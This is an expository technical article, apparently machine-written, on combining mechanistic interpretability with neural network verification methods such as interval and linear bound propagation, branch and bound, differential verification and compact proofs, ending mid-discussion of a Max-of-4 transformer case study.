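# Hybrid proofs about neural networks: combining mechanistic interpretation with automated bound propagation

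## Circuits, verifiers and how bounds are propagated

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are set by an automatic training procedure. Reading the weights directly explains very little, so mechanistic interpretability tries to recover from them the algorithm that the network carries out. Neural network verification, a branch of formal methods, proves limits on a network's outputs that hold for every input in a given region, whereas ordinary testing checks only a sample of inputs. Interpretation alone provides no guarantees. Verification does, but it doesn't explain how the network works, and its guarantees are often too weak to use on large or complicated networks.

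A small body of work combines mechanistic interpretation with automated bound propagation. Some researchers try to use an understanding of a network's mechanism to make proofs about the network tighter or to complete them with less computation. They derive the main term of the output from the interpretation and use computed bounds for the residual, the part that the interpretation leaves out. Others use a verifier to check whether the understanding is right. They give it a claim about a few components and look for a proof that covers a whole region of inputs.

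### Circuits and patching

Interpretability researchers usually state their findings as circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) represents the network as a graph whose nodes are neurons, convolution filters or larger units, depending on how much detail the researcher wants. A circuit is a part of that graph that the researcher hypothesises produces a given behaviour. The natural test is to run the circuit without the rest of the network. Components in the circuit still take inputs from components outside it, so the researcher replaces the missing activations with zeros, averages over a dataset, or activations recorded on another input. This replacement is called patching, or ablation.

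Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. Its output is the exclusive or (⊕) of all six, which equals 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Component v₁ computes x₂, v₂ and v₃ each compute x₁, v₄ and v₅ each compute x₁ ⊕ x₂, and v₆ computes x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0. The repeated values cancel, so the network outputs x₂. Patching every component except v₁ to zero leaves the output unchanged on all four possible inputs, so v₁ alone is a circuit for this behaviour. The pair v₂ and v₄ is also a circuit, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) is x₂, so matching the network's outputs is not enough to identify a single mechanism.

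Suppose a tester tries only inputs with x₁ = 0. Component v₄ on its own passes every test, since 0 ⊕ x₂ = x₂, but it gives the wrong answer when x₁ = 1. Testing all four inputs would reveal the error. A small colour image, however, consists of 3,072 numbers that vary almost continuously, so no list of test images comes close to covering the possibilities. Hadad and colleagues observe that a circuit can agree with its network at every sampled point and still disagree after a small change to the input. The patched values have the same weakness, because they also come from a finite sample. Tests can therefore refute a claim about a circuit's behaviour over a continuous region but can't prove it.

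### Bounds on a single neuron

A verifier is given an input region and a description of unsafe outputs, and must decide whether any input in the region leads to an unsafe output. Bound propagation does this by starting with bounds on the input and computing bounds on the result of each operation in turn, up to the network's output.

Interval bound propagation, the simplest form of bound propagation, tracks a lower and an upper bound for each activation. The activation function ReLU(x) = max(x, 0) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. It never decreases, so its output bounds come from applying it to the two ends of the input interval. For example, if x lies in [−1, 1], the output lies in [0, 1]. The lower bound of a weighted sum uses the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight. Propagating these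 bounds takes little more computation than running the network.

Interval arithmetic gives the exact range for the single neuron ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], but not for a network that outputs ReLU(x) − x. It subtracts [−1, 1] from [0, 1] and returns [−1, 2], while the true range is [0, 1], since the expression equals −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The computed interval is too wide because interval arithmetic treats ReLU(x) and x as independent, although both depend on the same input. An output of 2, for example, would require ReLU(x) = 1 and x = −1 at the same time, which is impossible.

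The error compounds with depth. Suppose one layer computes s = x + y and d = x − y, and the next computes (s + d)/2 and (s − d)/2, which equal x and y. If both inputs lie in [−1, 1], intervals give [−2, 2] for s and d and then [−2, 2] for the outputs, twice the true width. Ten such pairs of layers in a row also return the inputs unchanged, but the output intervals are 1,024 times the true width.

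Linear bound propagation avoids much of this by bounding each neuron with linear functions instead of constants. On [−1, 1], the graph of ReLU lies below the line (x + 1)/2, which joins its two endpoints, and above every line ax with a slope a between 0 and 1. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) used such pairs of lines in their method, CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. For an input that ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, their upper line is u(x − l)/(u − l). A neuron whose input range does not cross zero needs no approximation, because ReLU is a straight line there.

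CROWN works backwards from the output. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron by its upper line where the neuron's accumulated coefficient is positive and by its lower line where the coefficient is negative. For a lower bound, it does the reverse. This leaves a single linear function of the input, and the signs of its coefficients determine which corner of an input box maximizes it. The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN must first bound the input of every neuron in the earlier layers. For ReLU(x) − x, the upper line gives (x + 1)/2 − x = (1 − x)/2, which is at most 1. The lower line gives ax − x, which is 0 when a = 1, so CROWN recovers the true range, [0, 1].

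With slope a = 0, the same lower bound would have been −x, which falls to −1. For ReLU(x) on its own, however, a = 0 is better, because it gives the exact lower limit 0 while a = 1 gives −1. The best slope for a neuron therefore depends on what the later layers do with its output. Zhang and colleagues use a fixed rule, a = 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. On [−1, 1] every slope leaves the same area, so minimising the area does not favour any of them.

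The later method α-CROWN tunes the slopes by gradient descent to make the final bound as tight as possible. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes an implementation that keeps separate slopes for the lower and upper output bounds. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the proof holds even if the tuning stops early or settles on poor slopes.

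Zonotopes record shared dependence differently. A zonotope writes each activation as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, each ranging over [−1, 1], and activations that depend on the same input share symbols. If x = e₁, then ReLU(x) lies between the parallel lines x/2 and (x + 1)/2, so the zonotope represents it as 1/4 + e₁/2 + e₂/4, where the new symbol e₂ stands for the approximation error. Weighted sums preserve this form exactly, and one forward pass propagates the set through the network. This basic version requires the two lines to be parallel, which here loosens the lower bound on ReLU(x) from 0 to −1/2.

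| Output, for x in [−1, 1] | True range | Intervals | Zonotope | Linear bounds, best slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [−1/2, 1] | [0, 1] |
| ReLU(x) − x | [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | [−1/2, 1] | [0, 1] |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), as two separate neurons | 0 | [−1, 1] | [−1/2, 1/2] | [−1/2, 1/2] |

The last row shows an error that no choice of lines can remove. Two copies of one neuron always compute the same number, so their difference is zero. But each copy's lines enclose a triangle, and the calculation lets each copy lie anywhere in its own triangle. The upper bound is (x + 1)/2 − ax, and no choice of a brings its maximum below 1/2. Comparing a network with a circuit cut out of it also requires bounding the difference between two computations that are largely the same. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves a related result for attention, the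 operation by which language models move information between words. For second-order terms, methods that bound one operation at a time add separate maxima instead of finding the true joint maximum.

To show that a classifier scores the right class above a rival, verifiers such as LeCates and Wu's append the subtraction of the two scores to the network as a last linear layer and bound the margin, the gap between the scores, directly. This helps a little compared with bounding each score separately, because it preserves some of the dependence between them, though only the part that the bounding lines have carried to that layer. A mechanistic interpretation can go further, since it often consists of statements that two quantities rise together or cancel. Bound propagation loses these facts, and they are the main reason to expect that an interpretation could tighten a proof.

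### Splitting into cases, and solving exactly

Splitting the interval [−1, 1] at zero removes the problem with the two copies. On the left half both neurons output 0, and on the right half both output x, so their difference is 0 on each half. Branch and bound generalises this. It bounds the output over a region and, if the bound is too loose, splits the region and bounds each part. The split can divide the input box or fix the sign of one neuron's input. The tool α,β-CROWN combines optimised slopes with such splits and includes the constraint from each split in the bound calculation. Each neuron whose input could have either sign can double the number of cases, so k of them allow up to 2ᵏ. How many of those cases must be checked depends on how tight the bounds are.

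An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver uses logic for the same search. It takes a formula that mixes logical connectives with arithmetic and either returns values that satisfy the formula or proves that none exist. To prove a property, one writes its violation as a formula and has the solver show that the formula has no solution. For example, the property might be that ReLU(x) − x is never negative on [−1, 1]. If f is the neuron's output, the formula requires that either x > 0 and f = x, or x ≤ 0 and f = 0, and that f − x < 0. If x > 0, then f − x is 0, which is not negative. If x ≤ 0, the condition becomes −x < 0, which contradicts x ≤ 0. No solution exists, so the property holds for every x in the interval.

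Exact solving suits ReLU networks because there are finitely many sign patterns, and each leaves only linear inequalities, which linear programming can solve without approximation. The number of patterns can still be enormous. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) note in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that verifying such piecewise-linear networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm handles all cases in time polynomial in the network's size. Zhang and colleagues report that Reluplex, an early SMT-based verifier, could need several hours for one example on a network of 300 neurons, while CROWN handled more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. This comparison is somewhat favorable to CROWN, because Reluplex finds the exact distance to the nearest misclassified input, while CROWN finds only a lower bound on it.

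Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, contain two operations that do not break into linear pieces. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides by roughly their standard deviation. Exponentials make verification difficult in principle. Isac and colleagues prove that deciding every verification question about networks with sigmoid or tanh activations is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem, which has been open since the 1950s. They do not discuss softmax by name, but a softmax over two scores is the sigmoid of their difference, so the same obstacle applies.

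LayerNorm is less of a problem in theory, because its squares and roots belong to real arithmetic, which has a decision procedure. But that procedure is far too slow for a network, and a solver for linear arithmetic cannot use it. *Verisig* (2018) argues that the problem becomes decidable for sigmoid networks if every constraint may be violated by a fixed small amount.

Bound propagation needs only a line above the function and a line below it, not an exact solution. For smooth curves, tangents and chords provide these lines, which is why the method extends to transformers. The bounds may be loose there, however, because attention also multiplies varying quantities together.

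### Soundness, completeness and the state of the tools

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, though it may fail to certify a true one. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every claim of the kind it accepts. Intervals, zonotopes and CROWN without splitting are sound but incomplete, because their bounds may not settle a claim. Branch and bound over ReLU signs can be both sound and complete. A bound is vacuous if it is true but uninformative. For example, every network has an accuracy of at least 0%, and a lower bound on a margin that is far below zero doesn't show which class wins. Vacuous bounds are also hard to interpret because, as Ataei remarks of attention, a loose certificate looks the same as a fragile model.

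The best evidence on what verifiers can do comes from an annual competition in which the organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. α,β-CROWN ranks first in both *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. PyRAT, which relies on zonotopes, came third.

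The SuperSimple entry gives a rough idea of how much case splitting helps. It searches for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching. It proved 544 properties, while the winner proved 1,982. Part of this gap has other causes, though the rest is still large. SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics processor, and the designers of several benchmarks had removed the problems that plain CROWN could already solve.

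Verifiers are further from handling language models than the size of the largest network in the competition suggests. That network has 138 million parameters, but it is an image classifier built from convolutions and ReLUs. The benchmark for vision transformers uses two models, each two or three layers deep with at most 76,000 parameters. Its proposers also replaced LayerNorm with batch normalisation, which at test time is a fixed linear operation. By comparison, GPT-2 small, a modest language model from 2019, has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each.

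A verifier can also be sound in theory but have bugs in its code. Ladner and colleagues count 1 wrong answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for a newcomer, Agate, whose developer reports a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. These counts mix malformed counterexamples with false proofs, so they do not measure unsoundness alone. Rounding can also cause errors, because the theorems behind most verifiers assume real numbers, while computers use finite-precision ones. LeCates and Wu say that their guarantees, like those of comparable tools, hold only up to floating-point error. Verifiers usually return "holds" without a proof that someone else could check, so for now users have to trust the program. The competition's organisers name checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

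### Local and global claims

Most of these tools prove local claims, which cover every input near a given point x₀. For example, a tool may prove that the margin of the correct class stays positive for all x within distance ε of x₀. In the vision transformer benchmark, each colour value of each pixel may change by up to 1/255. The constants that CROWN produces also hold only within a ball around one input, although Zhang and colleagues call them "global bounds". Some problems in the competition cover much larger regions, and one set requires a proof that a safety property holds at every point of a bounded state space with two to six dimensions. Such a claim has the same logical form as a local one, since a single counterexample refutes it.

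In compact proofs, a global claim is that the network answers correctly with probability at least b on an input drawn from a fixed distribution. This probability is an average over inputs, so one exception barely changes it. An average accuracy of 99% also does not guarantee a correct answer on any particular input, so neither kind of theorem replaces the other.

The term "certified accuracy" can blur the distinction. Ladner and colleagues list an image classifier with a standard accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04% at a radius of 2/255. The lower figure is the share of 10,000 test images for which a verifier proved the local claim. Extending this result to all images of that kind would require a statistical argument from the sample, because nobody can write down the distribution of natural images.

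When the input distribution is given explicitly, local proofs can be combined into a global one. If we divide the inputs into non-overlapping groups and prove for some of the groups that the network gets every member right, its accuracy is at least the sum of those groups' probabilities. If each group holds a single input, the proof consists of running the network on every input. This gives the exact accuracy but quickly becomes infeasible, since there are already 10²⁰ ten-symbol sequences over an alphabet of 100 symbols. If one group holds all the inputs, the bound is almost certain to be vacuous. A compact proof, which takes much less computation to check than running the network on every input, needs large groups whose members the network handles in the same way. An account of the network's mechanism is a natural place to look for such groups.

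## Turning an interpretation into a claim that a proof can use

Interpretability researchers usually state their findings in words, such as "this part of the network copies the largest number in the list". A proof needs an equation or inequality and the set of inputs it covers. It also needs a bound on how far the network departs from the description, because trained weights almost never carry out an algorithm exactly.

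Such a claim can take two forms. An additive claim splits the network's output into a main term and a residual. A layer-by-layer claim matches each layer of the network with one step of the algorithm and allows some error at each step.

### The main term and the residual

Write the network as f(x) = g(x) + r(x), where g is the main term and r is the residual. In a classifier, f(x) is a list of scores, one per class, and the network answers y when f_y(x) is greater than f_t(x) for every rival class t. Substituting g + r for f and rearranging gives

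g_y(x) − g_t(x) > r_t(x) − r_y(x) for every rival t.

The left side is the main term's margin, which we can work out from the interpretation. The right side measures how much the residual favours the rival. We don't know its value at every input, but an upper bound is enough. If r_t − r_y never exceeds R_t in the region, the network answers y wherever in the region g_y − g_t is greater than R_t for every rival t. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since r_t − r_y may be much smaller than R_t at a particular input.

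As with the scores themselves, it is better to bound the difference r_t − r_y directly, because anything that raises or lowers all the scores by the same amount cancels. If we know only that each residual lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the main term needs a margin above 1.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) call this kind of argument a pessimal ablation in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. It gives the unexplained parts of a network the values that hurt performance most, rather than zeros or averages, so the result holds whatever those parts do. Their theorems are global claims about accuracy. The margin condition gives such a claim directly, because accuracy is at least the total probability of the inputs on which the condition holds for the correct answer.

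Any function can serve as g, because r is whatever remains. With g = 0, the residual is the whole network and we have gained nothing. With g = f, the residual disappears, but the main term is as hard to analyse as the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses the term "trivial interpretation" for a circuit that serves as its own description. A useful main term is simple enough that we can find its margins without running it on every input, and close enough to f that the residual is small. The theorem is equally valid if g comes from a mistaken account of the network that happens to produce nearly the same numbers, so a successful proof of this kind is only partial evidence for the interpretation behind it.

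### A worked example

Consider a small network with one input x between −1 and 1:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x + 1 − 0.2 ReLU(x − 0.5).

Suppose f(x) is the margin of the correct answer over the only alternative. We want to prove that f(x) is positive and, if possible, find its minimum.

Interval bound propagation takes the worst value of each term separately. The first term contributes at least 0, and the second and third each contribute at least −1. In the last term, x − 0.5 is at most 0.5, so it contributes at least −0.1. The resulting lower bound is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 − 0.1 = −1.1, which does not determine the sign of f.

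Linear bounds do better. The first neuron gets a lower line ax, and the other two, whose coefficients are negative, get upper lines. For ReLU(−x) the line is (1 − x)/2. For ReLU(x − 0.5), whose input runs from −1.5 to 0.5, it is (x + 1)/4. Together these give

f(x) ≥ ax − (1 − x)/2 − x + 1 − 0.05(x + 1) = 0.45 + (a − 0.55)x.

The minimum of the right side over the interval is 0.45 − |a − 0.55|. A slope of 0 gives −0.1, and a slope of 1, which CROWN's fixed rule would choose here, gives 0. The best slope, 0.55, gives 0.45. No slope can do better, because the bound at x = 0 is 0.45 for every a.

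We can interpret the first two neurons of this network as a pair that computes x, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is x − 0 when x is positive and 0 − (−x) when x is negative. The next term subtracts x, leaving f(x) = 1 − 0.2 ReLU(x − 0.5). The main term is 1 and the residual is between −0.1 and 0, so even interval arithmetic now gives a lower bound of 0.9, which is the true minimum, reached at x = 1.

| Method | Lower bound on f |
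|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.1 |
| Linear bounds, slope 0 | −0.1 |
| Linear bounds, slope 1 | 0 |
| Linear bounds, best slope | 0.45 |
| Identity, then intervals on the residual | 0.9 |
| One split at x = 0, then linear bounds | 0.9 |

The last row shows that a verifier can reach the same answer without any interpretation, so looking for the identity by hand isn't worthwhile for a network this small. On the left half of the interval, the first and third neurons output 0 and the second outputs −x, so f is exactly 1. On the right half, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so f is 1 − 0.2 ReLU(x − 0.5). The upper line for the remaining neuron is now x/2, so f is at least 1 − 0.1x, which is at least 0.9.

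The verifier can need far more cases when there are many pairs. Suppose the network has k inputs, each between −1 and 1, and a term ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(−xᵢ) − xᵢ for each input, along with the constant 1 and a single correction, −0.2 ReLU(x₁ − 0.5). The true minimum is still 0.9, but even with the best slopes, linear bounds lose 0.5 on every pair that the verifier has not split. With 20 pairs and no splits, the lower bound is −9.05. To prove that f is at least 0.6, the verifier must split every pair in every case, so it needs 2²⁰ cases, slightly more than a million. According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), practical implementations typically set a time limit and return an inconclusive answer when it runs out.

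Proving the identity takes almost no computation by comparison, because the proof has two cases and then applies to all 20 pairs. A verifier could get the same reduction by treating each pair as a separate problem, with 40 cases in total, but it would need the pairing of neurons, which an interpretation supplies. Splitting still takes little computation when few neurons can change sign, or when the margin is large enough to absorb the losses on pairs left unsplit.

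The gain came from using the identity to rewrite the residual without the cancelling neurons. Giving the verifier the main term alone wouldn't help. Subtracting 1 from f and bounding the difference with linear bounds gives −0.55, and adding the 1 back gives 0.45 again.

The identity must also hold exactly, which it rarely does with trained weights. Suppose the pair is 0.98 ReLU(x) − 1.03 ReLU(−x). It equals x minus an error of 0.02 ReLU(x) + 0.03 ReLU(−x), which must be included in the residual. Intervals then bound the residual below by −0.02 − 0.03 − 0.1 = −0.15, so f is at least 0.85. Linear bounds on the same residual give −0.12, so f is at least 0.88, the true minimum. Without the rewriting, linear bounds on the whole network give only 0.435. The approximate identity is therefore still very useful, but the errors from multiple pairs add up. Thirty such pairs with separate inputs could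 use up 0.9 of the margin, and a better bounding method could not recover it, because all the errors occur at once for some inputs.

### Bounding the difference as one network

In the worked example, the residual could be written down by hand. More often the main term is a program or a second network, and the residual is f − g. Bounding f and g separately and subtracting the results can give a very loose bound, because it ignores the fact that f and g receive the same input. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with f(x) = 2.1x and g(x) = 2x on [−1, 1]. The separate ranges are [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2], and subtracting them gives [−4.1, 4.1]. The true difference is 0.1x, which has the range [−0.1, 0.1].

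The remedy is to build a single network that feeds x to both f and g and subtracts their outputs. For these two straight lines, linear bounds on the combined network give the exact answer. With ReLUs, sharing the input helps less. The true range of ReLU(2.1x) − ReLU(2x) is [0, 0.1]. Separate intervals give [−2, 2.1], and linear bounds with the best slopes on the combined network give [−1, 1.05]. This range is half as wide but still far too loose, for the same reason as with two copies of one neuron.

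Paulsen and colleagues remove most of this looseness by pairing each neuron in f with its counterpart in g and tracking the difference between them. If the inputs to two paired neurons differ by d, their ReLU outputs differ by an amount between 0 and d. Here d is 0.1x, and the bound becomes [−0.1, 0.1]. In a slightly larger example, g is a copy of a four-neuron network with its weights rounded to whole numbers. Analyzing the two networks separately bounds the difference by [−25.76, 22.93], analyzing them as one combined network gives [−21.36, 19.13], and tracking paired differences gives [−0.53, 6.81]. Their tool proved 745 of 842 properties of compressed networks, while none of the tools they compared it with proved more than 413.

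*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses one zonotope for each of two runs and a third for the difference between them. All three must use the same noise symbols, or the bound on the difference is no tighter than subtracting the separate zonotopes. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a network's outputs on two nearby inputs, and splits on whether a neuron's input is larger in one run than in the other. This solved more of 817 problems than splitting on the sign of each neuron's input, but the method is still incomplete.

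Pairing works best when the two networks are nearly the same. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) compares networks with pruned copies of themselves. When the copies had not been retrained, tracking differences certified 37 cases that analyzing each network separately could not, and missed one that separate analysis certified. A circuit cut out of a network has the same advantage because all its neurons have counterparts in the network, so Hadad and colleagues feed both the same input. But a formula has no neurons to pair, and the neurons of a stand-in network with a different design don't correspond to the original's, so in those cases the proof can relate the two only through their shared input.

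*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) deals with this situation in language models. Researchers often interpret these models through a substitute network whose internal units, called features, are easier to label. A transcoder is a substitute for a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that processes every word separately. It takes the same input as the MLP and is trained to reproduce its output with only a few active features. A sparse autoencoder is instead trained to reproduce the activations that pass from one layer to the next. Either substitute can serve as the main term for its layer, with its reconstruction error as the residual.

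Ladner and Althoff call a substitute δ-equivalent to the original on a set of activations if their outputs differ by at most δ in every coordinate, for every activation in the set. They build one network that computes the difference between the outputs, use a verifier to check whether a given δ holds, and search for the smallest δ it can prove. Attacks that search for large differences give a lower bound on δ. For GPT-2's layer 1, they proved a δ below 1 for the autoencoder on a typical test sentence, which is comparable to the changes that adversarial inputs cause in the model's own activations. The proven δ was larger for later layers, and the verifier's looseness can't explain all of the increase, because the errors found by attacks grew as well.

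Training the autoencoder with verification in mind cut the proved δ at layer 6 by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features on a sentence provably remained among the most active under the allowed changes. A small reconstruction error therefore does not make the interpretation stable. Some of the instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced by a synonym. δ also does not enter the margin condition directly, because it bounds an error inside the network, which later layers may enlarge before it reaches the output.

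### Matching the network step by step

A layer-by-layer claim is more informative about the mechanism, because the intermediate results must match as well as the answer. The idea comes from abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. It replaces a program's exact values with descriptions of them, such as "between −1 and 1", and gives each real operation an abstract counterpart that works on descriptions. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) gives the usual condition for soundness. For every description and every value it covers, the result of the abstract operation on the description must cover the result of the real operation on the value. If every step in a chain is sound, the whole chain is sound. Interval bound propagation is an example in which the descriptions are intervals.

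*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal et al., 2024) applies the same scheme to meaningful descriptions, such as "the third clause is x₀ or x₁". An abstraction map α translates activations into these descriptions, and a concretization map γ translates descriptions back into activations. The interpretation is a program with one step for each component of the network. It must satisfy four axioms, each with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from a given distribution.

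Let Tᵢ be the network's i-th component and Sᵢ the matching step of the program. Component equivalence requires that, on the activations h that actually reach Tᵢ,

αᵢ(Tᵢ(h)) = Sᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(h)).

In words, running the component and then translating must give the same symbols as translating first and then running the step. Prefix equivalence compares the same symbols but runs the program from the beginning, so errors from earlier steps carry forward. The two remaining axioms concern the final answer. Component replaceability replaces one component with its abstract step, uses γ to turn the result back into activations, and requires the rest of the network to give the same answer as before. Prefix replaceability does the same with all the steps up to i.

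Errors in separate components can compound, so Palumbo and colleagues also test prefixes, meaning the first i steps together. If each step fails on at most a fraction ε of inputs, different steps could fail on different inputs, so we can conclude only that the first i steps all succeed on at least a fraction 1 − iε of inputs. At ε = 0.01, this bound falls to zero at 100 steps.

The main case study is a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula has a solution. Each formula has ten clauses and up five true-or-false variables, and each clause requires at least one of two conditions to hold. The network is right on 99.76% of test formulas. Its first layer reads the formula and stores each clause at the position of the clause's second condition. Its second layer tests possible solutions. Of the second layer's 512 hidden neurons, 34 matter, and each becomes active for formulas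 that certain assignments of the variables satisfy. One strongly active neuron is enough to make the network answer "satisfiable".

Palumbo and colleagues translated the first layer's activations by comparing them with a standard vector for each possible clause and picking the clause whose vector was most similar. For the hidden neurons, α records whether each activation exceeds 0.5. They tried two descriptions of these neurons. The simpler one lists the assignments that activate each neuron. The other is a decision tree, which can also show that an assignment makes a neuron less active. The table gives their estimates of ε, each the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

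| Part of the network | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Hidden neurons, decision trees | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| Hidden neurons, simple lists | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
| Output, after decision trees | 0.0128 | 0.0043 | 0.0128 | 0.0043 |
| Output, after simple lists | 0.0029 | 0.0043 | 0.0029 | 0.0043 |

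The simple lists describe what the neurons do less well but preserve the network's answer better, so checking only the answer would have favoured the worse description. The replaceability figures also depend on γ giving active neurons a value of 2, well above the threshold of 0.5. Without this boost, substituting the decision trees could change about a quarter of the answers.

The choice of translation maps can make an interpretation look more accurate than it is. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a known interpretation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. For the middle step, rounding the symbols to one decimal place gave an ε of 1, the worst possible value. Treating symbols as equal whenever they had the same effect on later steps gave a perfect match. If α can be any function, it can also do part of the computation that the interpretation attributes to the network. Restricting α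 to simple maps, such as linear ones, limits this problem.

None of these ε values is proven, because they all come from samples. The addition network has only 113² = 12,769 possible inputs, so one could easily check them all, but there are far too many formulas to do the same. Palumbo and colleagues do make one argument about the first layer that covers every formula without enumerating them. To find the least attention from the second condition in a clause to the first, they give the first condition its lowest possible attention score and everything else its highest. The resulting share of attention is a guaranteed minimum.

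A fully provable version of the layer-by-layer claim would replace probabilities with worst cases. The distance between αᵢ(Tᵢ(h)) and Sᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(h)) would have to be at most some number eᵢ for every activation h in a set Hᵢ₋₁. Each set would also have to contain every activation the previous component can produce. A verifier could then check one component at a time. Ladner and Althoff propose a plan of this kind for whole language models. It would bound the substitute's error in each layer over a box of activations, then check that all the layer's possible outputs fall inside the next layer's box.

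So far they have carried out only the first half. Their sets come from sampled activations at each layer, so an adversarial input could push activations outside them. For the autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2, the set was about five times too small to connect with the layer before it. Enlarging it would close that gap but loosen the bounds there, and could force larger sets in every later layer. They also suggest spending more computation on tighter bounds or retraining parts of the model so that its outputs vary less.

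## Proving the accuracy of an attention model that finds the largest number

In a study presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, Gross and colleagues used their interpretation of a transformer far smaller than GPT-2 to prove a theorem about it. The network reads four whole numbers and outputs the largest, a task they call Max-of-4.

Each input is a sequence of four tokens, and each token is a whole number from 0 to 63. That makes 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million, all equally likely. The network has one layer with one attention head, and no MLP, LayerNorm or biases. It represents each token as 32 numbers, scores all 64 possible answers at the last position and picks the answer with the highest score. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random seeds, each on 384,000 sequences, less than 2.5% of the total. On average the copies answer 99.92% of all sequences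 correctly. This figure is exact because the researchers ran the network on every input, which was feasible only up to a length of four tokens. They could therefore compare each proven bound with the true accuracy.

### Where the head looks and what it copies

An attention head computes a score for each position in the sequence, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and uses the weights to average information from those positions. Gross and colleagues split the network into three paths. The QK circuit computes the attention scores. Each score depends mainly on the last token, known as the query, and on the token at the position being scored, known as the key. The OV circuit determines how much the head adds to each of the 64 answers when it attends to a given token. The direct path carries the query token to the output without going through the head.

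Softmax is the only nonlinear step, so multiplying the weight matrices reduces each path to a 64-by-64 table. The QK table lists an attention score for every query-key pair, the OV table lists what each attended token adds to each answer, and the direct-path table lists what each query adds. Two much smaller tables hold the effects of position.

The tables show that the head pays more attention to larger numbers, almost regardless of the query, and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a token by 1 raises its attention score by 1.24 on average, which multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the OV table, the largest entry in each row lies on the diagonal for tokens above about 6, so attending to 40 favours the answer 40. Copying is less reliable for the smallest tokens, but one of these is the maximum in only about 0.01% of sequences. The direct path and the position tables have small entries.

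To check how well the QK table fits this account, Gross and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by size. Every row of a rank-one matrix is a multiple of the same row. The largest component of the QK table is about 620 times the size of the next. It is nearly constant across queries and rises steadily with the key, so it represents the rule "attend to larger tokens". It can serve as the main term for the attention scores, with the other components as the residual.

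### The form of the proofs

Each proof of a lower bound on accuracy combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program takes the weights of any network of this design and returns a number, and the argument shows that this number never exceeds the network's accuracy. Running the program on a trained network completes the proof. The record of that run is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

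The interpretation only guides the design of the program. The program would still return a valid bound for a network that did not use the size of its tokens, though the bound would probably be very low.

Pessimal ablation is much stricter than the ablations that interpretability researchers normally use. Setting the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero changes the average accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%, so by the usual standard this part does not matter. But a proof about the real network must allow for this part's least favourable values. Finding those values separately for each of 16.8 million sequences would take as long as running the network on all of them. Gross and colleagues therefore construct a relaxation, a smaller set of artificial worst cases chosen so that if the network gets them right, it must also get many real sequences right.

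### From all sequences to pure ones

The brute-force proof, which runs the network on every sequence, takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion.

The cubic proof requires checking far fewer cases. It relies on pure sequences, which contain at most three distinct tokens: the maximum, the query and one other. Gross and colleagues prove that the network is right on a sequence if it is right on every pure sequence that can be built from the same tokens with the same maximum and query.

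The proof has to use the fact that softmax makes the weight on each position depend on the token there. The obvious argument is that a weighted average never exceeds its largest item, so the worst case is a head that puts all its weight on the most misleading token. But with no weight on the maximum, the model would get the answer wrong, so the lower bound on accuracy would be 0%.

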